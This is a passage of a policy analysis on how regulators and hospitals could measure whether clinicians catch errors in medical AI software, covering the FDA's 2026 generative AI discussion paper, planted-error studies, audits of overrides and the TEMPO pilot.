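| New York City test | How much weight the ranking gets | Differs between hospitals |
| California privacy test | Whether the oncologist understands and analyzes the output and can change the decision | Outside the rules if she does |

Makers or hospitals could respond to each test without improving the rankings. Under the American rule, the maker can supply more documents. Under a test like New York's, hospitals could list the ranking as one of several equal factors. Under California's, they could train their oncologists and keep records of what each one considered, which costs more but might catch some errors. Under Rule 11, the maker could limit the program's stated purpose to less dangerous decisions. That would make patients safer if doctors respected the limit, but a regulator would have to monitor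 how they used the program to know whether they did.

An influence test also has a drawback that the others don't. Oncologists will rely more on a program as it proves itself, so the best program would face the most regulation. A program that doctors ignored would face the least, which is partly reasonable because it can't do much damage. But the maker can't know before sale how much each hospital will rely on its program. It can estimate how badly a wrong chemotherapy drug would hurt a patient, so a harm test is easier to apply before anyone is exposed to the software.

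## Ways to tie lighter oversight to review that works

Lawmakers could base lighter oversight not only on whether a clinician can review the output, but also on how much harm a wrong output would do, how often clinicians catch one, or what the maker and the hospital do once the software is in use. Someone would have to measure these things and pay for the work.

| Approach | What someone measures | Who mainly pays |
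|---|---|---|
| Grading by autonomy and harm | How independently the program acts, how harmful a wrong output is, and test results scaled to both | Maker |
| Planted errors before sale | How often typical users reject wrong and correct advice | Maker |
| Planted errors in routine use | The same rates among a hospital's own clinicians | Hospital |
| Audits of real decisions | Whether accepted and overridden advice was right | Hospital |
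| Registration, incident reports and published results | Which programs exist, what has visibly gone wrong, and how each performed in tests | Maker |
| Oversight of the hospital | Whether the hospital tests and monitors the software it uses | Hospital |

### Grading by autonomy and harm

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 18, 2026, outlines a graded approach but does not set policy. The FDA described the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and left open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The paper's ideas apply only to devices, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains, so they wouldn't reach exempt software unless Congress changed the exemption.

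The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on it:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event;
- giving information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
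- taking action, such as prescribing a drug, under a clinician's supervision;
- taking action with full autonomy.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust a daily insulin dose, ranks high even though it is only information. Among programs that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

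The idea has a forerunner. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a table that sorts medical software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

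The American Medical Association complained that this table leaves out whether a system is fully autonomous, with no human able to intervene, according to its *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*. The FDA's new axis would fill that gap.

A graded system would separate programs that the exemption treats alike. A mammogram reminder and a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can both be exempt today. On the FDA's axes, the reminder would score low, while the chemotherapy program would score high for harm even though an oncologist makes the decision.

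But the grid counts supervision without measuring how well it works. A function that acts under a doctor's supervision has the same position whether the doctor catches 20% of its errors or 80%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the assessment of harm to consider whether there is a human reviewer, how qualified the reviewer is, and how urgent the decision is. Qualifications are a better guide than presence alone, but wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they were qualified and had trained for the task.

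More usefully, the FDA is also considering a higher rank for measurements, signal processing and laboratory tests, because users often can't verify those outputs. The same reasoning would apply to a treatment ranking drawn from thousands of records that the doctor can't see. The FDA may also rank functions for patients higher than those for clinicians, since patients are less able to recognize errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The Chamber opposes any such presumption, pointing out that a tool that gives a patient information to discuss at her next appointment is far less risky than one that tells her to change her medication now.

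Makers could try to get a lower grade by changing their products' wording. The FDA has anticipated some of this. It would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" might not make it less directive. For chatbots, it would consider how a realistic conversation might develop.

The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples and warns against sharp category lines because makers would design around them instead of reducing risk. The Chamber would use the axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, not to assign its legal class. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III or what testing each part would require. Formal policy could be years away. The FDA has received more than 500 comments with widely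 differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The AMA summarizes its own response as a call for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports innovation.

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

A device's position on the grid would determine how much testing it needs. The FDA models the tests on how doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice.

In the exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, the maker would test the finished product, not just the AI model inside it. Innolitics lists ten areas, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose, calculates doses correctly and works equally well for different groups of patients. The communication area includes automation bias. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the FDA suggests comparing a device's performance with the consensus of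 a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods:

1. running the device on past patients' data;
2. shadow deployment, in which the device works on current patients but clinicians don't see its output;
3. consultations with actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
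5. a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

Tests on past data and shadow deployment can show how often the software is wrong, but not how often a doctor would catch the mistakes, because no doctor is using the output to treat anyone. A maker that wanted lighter oversight because clinicians review the output would need a test in which clinicians see the advice and make the decision. The Chamber objects to the label "competency" because it suggests general ability, and would rather test how well a device performs each task it is sold for. Testing by task would suit reviewers too, because a doctor may easily catch wrong doses but hardly ever notice missing diagnoses.

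The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmark tests periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for declining performance as patients or the underlying model change.

Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, strongly favors the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also notes that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own products.

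Monitoring also finds faults only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a program gives 100,000 recommendations a month and an update raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. Clinicians review a random 300 outputs each quarter and report a problem if they find seven or more errors. They have about a four in five chance of detecting the change in the first quarter, but by the end of that quarter the program has given about 6,000 additional wrong recommendations. If doctors catch half of these, about 3,000 get through. The trade is therefore safer when doctors reliably catch errors, and someone would have to establish that they do before the program is sold.

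### Planted errors before sale

A maker could show that review works by giving clinicians realistic cases in which some of the program's recommendations are deliberately wrong. The FDA already recommends similar testing for other purposes. Its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* advises makers to test a finished design with at least 15 people from each group of users. A study of clinicians' review could involve about as many people but would count the wrong recommendations they reject.

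Suppose a regulator wants to know whether oncologists catch 50% or 80% of the exempt cancer program's errors. Ten oncologists who did not help develop the program each review its recommendations for 30 cases, in their usual record system and at their usual pace. Three of the 30 recommendations each doctor sees are wrong, and no two doctors get the same errors. An independent panel has agreed beforehand which treatments are acceptable in each case. Researchers record whether the doctor accepts each recommendation and, if she rejects it, what she orders instead.

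If all the answers were independent, 20 wrong recommendations would be enough. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, doctors who really catch 50% of errors would pass about 2% of the time, and doctors who catch 80% would pass about 80% of the time. But one doctor's answers tend to be similar, so the study needs more, by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of wrong recommendations per doctor and *ρ* is the correlation between one doctor's answers. With three per doctor and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4, which raises the requirement from 20 wrong recommendations to 28. The study has 30. It also has 270 correct recommendations, which are enough for a reasonable estimate of how often doctors reject good advice.

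Researchers would need about 55 wrong recommendations for each version of the program to detect a difference between catch rates of 50% and 80%, for example when comparing a version with explanations to one without. The required sample grows quickly as the rates get closer. If the law required a catch rate above 70% and doctors actually caught 80%, the maker would need about 215 wrong recommendations to have the same chance of proving that doctors met the requirement.

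Which errors are planted matters more than how many. A maker will get an excellent catch rate if it plants tenfold overdoses and a poor one if it plants subtle mistakes in ranking. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, preferably from mistakes the program made in validation, and report results separately for the most dangerous ones.

The study would probably still overstate how many errors reviewers catch in routine work, because a tenth of the advice is wrong and the reviewers know it is a test. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find objects in artificial images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 1% of the recommendations in the oncology study were wrong, doctors would have to review 3,000 cases instead of 300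 to see 30 errors. At three minutes a case, that would take 150 hours instead of 15.

### What catch rate to require

American law already requires laboratory staff who review Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer to take a test every year, normally on ten slides, and score at least 90%. The test is practical because experts have agreed on the answer for each slide. Such agreement is harder to reach for cancer treatments.

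The required catch rate should depend on how often the software is wrong, since a program that is rarely wrong needs less correction. A regulator could limit the share of all cases in which the clinician misses wrong advice, which is the program's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she misses. If the limit were 2%, she would have to catch 80% of the errors from a program that is wrong in 10% of cases, and 50% from one that is wrong in 4%. A program that is wrong in 2% of cases would meet the limit without a reviewer. The limit should be lower for more dangerous errors.

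Such a rule would need a second limit, on how often doctors reject correct advice. Otherwise a maker could raise the catch rate by adding so many warnings that doctors distrusted everything its product recommended. With both limits, makers would have a reason to look for designs that help doctors tell good advice from bad, such as the confidence signals that the nudge trial in Pakistan is testing.

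### Planted errors in routine use

A study done before a program is sold can't show whether doctors still catch its errors after two years of use. Airport security checks its screeners continuously. Baggage X-ray systems with threat image projection occasionally add a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. A message tells the screener that the threat was fictional if she flags it, or that she missed it if she doesn't, and her managers can see her record. The added pictures also make threats less rare, which should help her stay alert.

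A hospital could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. If one in 200 recommendations were planted, a doctor who sees 40 a day would see about one planted recommendation a week, or 45 in a working year. If she caught 36 of those, her true catch rate would probably be between 66% and 89%. That range is too wide to judge her individually, but results from 50 such doctors would give the hospital a good estimate of how well its reviewers do as a group.

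A planted recommendation could reach a patient. A doctor who accepts one may tell a nurse to prepare the drug before the software can withdraw the recommendation, whereas a screener who misses a fictional gun harms nobody. Patients might also object to deliberately false advice about their care, even if it lasts only seconds.

Fictional patients would be safer. They would suit pathologists or pharmacists, who work through queues of cases and often never meet the patient, but a family doctor would recognize at once that a patient isn't hers. Planted errors could also make clinicians more suspicious of good advice, so a hospital that uses them should check whether clinicians are rejecting correct advice more often.

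### Audits of overrides

An audit uses decisions that clinicians have already made, so it adds no risk. A law could require hospitals to have independent clinicians read a random sample of cases and judge whether the software's advice was right, ideally without seeing what the doctor did. The sample must include advice that doctors accepted, because a review of overrides alone can't find the wrong advice that doctors followed. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, auditors must read about 600 cases to find 30 wrong recommendations, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes a case.

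They could save time by focusing on cases where a second program disagrees with the first, but they would then miss mistakes that both programs make. They also couldn't judge some decisions, because the doctor had a good reason for an override but didn't write it down.

The FDA's idea of having clinicians review samples of real outputs is close to such an audit. If the reviewers also recorded whether the treating doctor had accepted each output, they could estimate the catch rate with little extra work. A rule should require hospitals to report that rate and the wrong-rejection rate instead of the override rate.

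### Lighter duties and the FDA's pilot

Congress could keep the exemption but require makers to register their exempt programs and report incidents, as Australia does. If makers also had to publish each program's error rates for different groups of patients, hospitals could compare products before buying.

Many devices rely on general-purpose AI models. The FDA has proposed that the developers of these models could voluntarily give it confidential information about training data, known failures and updates. That would help FDA reviewers, but a hospital choosing between two products couldn't see the information.

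When the FDA requested comments on monitoring AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after the devices are sold, MedTech Dive reported. Cordovano, speaking for patients at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, said they have "no idea" where AI is being applied in their care. She cited a survey in which about 91% of respondents wanted to know when AI played a part in decisions about them, and asked for a structured way for patients to give feedback, according to MedTech Dive. Patients can sometimes spot an error that the doctor and the software both missed, such as an outdated medication list, but they have less reason to look for one if they don't know software was involved.

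*TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms of an FDA pilot that combines lighter review with continuing duties for a small number of devices. The pilot began taking applications in January 2026 and isn't limited to generative AI. It covers devices for clinician-supervised outpatient care of conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, when providers use them under a new Medicare payment program. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

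A participant can offer its device without the premarket authorization the law would otherwise require. In return, the FDA expects the participant to register the device, collect data on patient outcomes and eventually apply for authorization. The agency also suggests that applicants propose regular reports on harms and new risks, for instance every six months. Before admitting a device, the agency considers whether there is a reasonable expectation of benefit and a potential for serious risk. According to Hogan Lovells, providers must obtain "enhanced consent" from patients, which includes telling them that the device is in an FDA pilot.

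The first participant, announced in July, was a glucose program from Dexcom. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses under study. The pilot now has four participants. Two of their products use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One, from Limbic, is an AI voice agent that provides therapy by telephone and is overseen by a clinician. MedTech Dive reported that patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health.

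The other, Cadence's HypertensionOS, helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication, so it could provide evidence about human review. Cadence (2026) describes the product as supporting "clinician-supervised" management. But the information the FDA suggests applicants submit covers patients' outcomes and harms, not how often clinicians correct the software. If patients' blood pressure improves, the cause could be the software, the clinicians who overruled it, or the extra attention patients received. Cadence could help separate these by recording what the software proposed, what the clinician ordered and, in a sample of cases, which was better.

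Using the pilot as a model, the FDA could also make its enforcement discretion for other software, such as the program that names a single antibiotic, conditional on registration, incident reports or a planted-error study. It could do this without Congress, but it would need a change in the law to ask the same of programs that meet all four criteria.

### Oversight of the hospital

Hospitals control many of the conditions for good review. They decide how many patients a doctor sees, how the software appears in her records and whether anyone reads the validation study. A regulator or accreditor could therefore inspect a hospital to see whether it tests each program on its own patients, measures how often clinicians catch its errors and stops using programs that perform badly. Hall Render already advises organizations that use generative AI to plan for local testing, review of outputs, user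 training and incident reporting.

A 2026 proposal by Scott Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, concerns models built in academic medical centers. There is a good case for relying on a center to test a model it built. As both maker and user, the center can't blame an outside vendor, and it has the patient records and specialists needed for testing. But it would also be judging its own product, and its researchers' careers may depend on the model's success. An outside body should at least choose the test cases.

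Clinical laboratories offer a precedent. Under a 1988 law, the federal government certifies and inspects laboratories, and they must regularly analyze samples so that an outside program can check their results against the correct ones. In 2024 the FDA tried to phase in device rules for tests that laboratories design themselves, but a federal court in Texas struck down the attempt in March 2025. The comparison is imperfect because choosing a cancer treatment, unlike measuring potassium in a blood sample, may have several reasonable answers.

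Any lighter treatment for a center's own model should end when the center gives or sells it to others. The sepsis model that performed poorly in Michigan shows that a developer's figures may be a poor guide to how a model will perform at a different hospital. Oversight of hospitals also works least well at those whose patients need it most, since a small rural hospital may have nobody to run the tests. Such a hospital could share a testing service with its neighbors, or use only programs that a larger hospital with similar patients has tested.

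### The cost to small developers

The strongest practical objection to measured review is that it would cost small developers most. A planted-error study costs about the same whether a product has ten customers or a thousand. If it cost $200,000, a company with 1,000 hospital customers would spend $200 per hospital, while a company with ten would spend $20,000 per hospital. The small company would also have to pay for the study before it had sold anything. Innolitics warns that the cost of evidence can bankrupt companies before they reach the market.

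The large company might then face fewer competitors, and patients could lose useful tools. A rule could limit the damage by requiring the study only where a wrong output could cause serious harm, so the developer of a vaccination reminder would only have to register. A small developer of a riskier program could start with a few closely monitored hospitals and complete the study as its sales grew, although the first patients would bear more of the risk.

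Shared test cases would cut costs further. A public body could write cases with agreed answers for common conditions and lend them to any maker. Innolitics sees signs that the FDA is open to common benchmarks of this kind. The body would have to keep the cases secret and replace them often, since AI models trained on them would score too well. Each maker would still need examples of wrong recommendations typical of its own program.

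These methods wouldn't help much with a program for a rare disease, because there may be too few specialists for a study. A regulator would then have to accept weaker evidence that doctors catch the program's errors, or risk losing a tool for patients who have few others.
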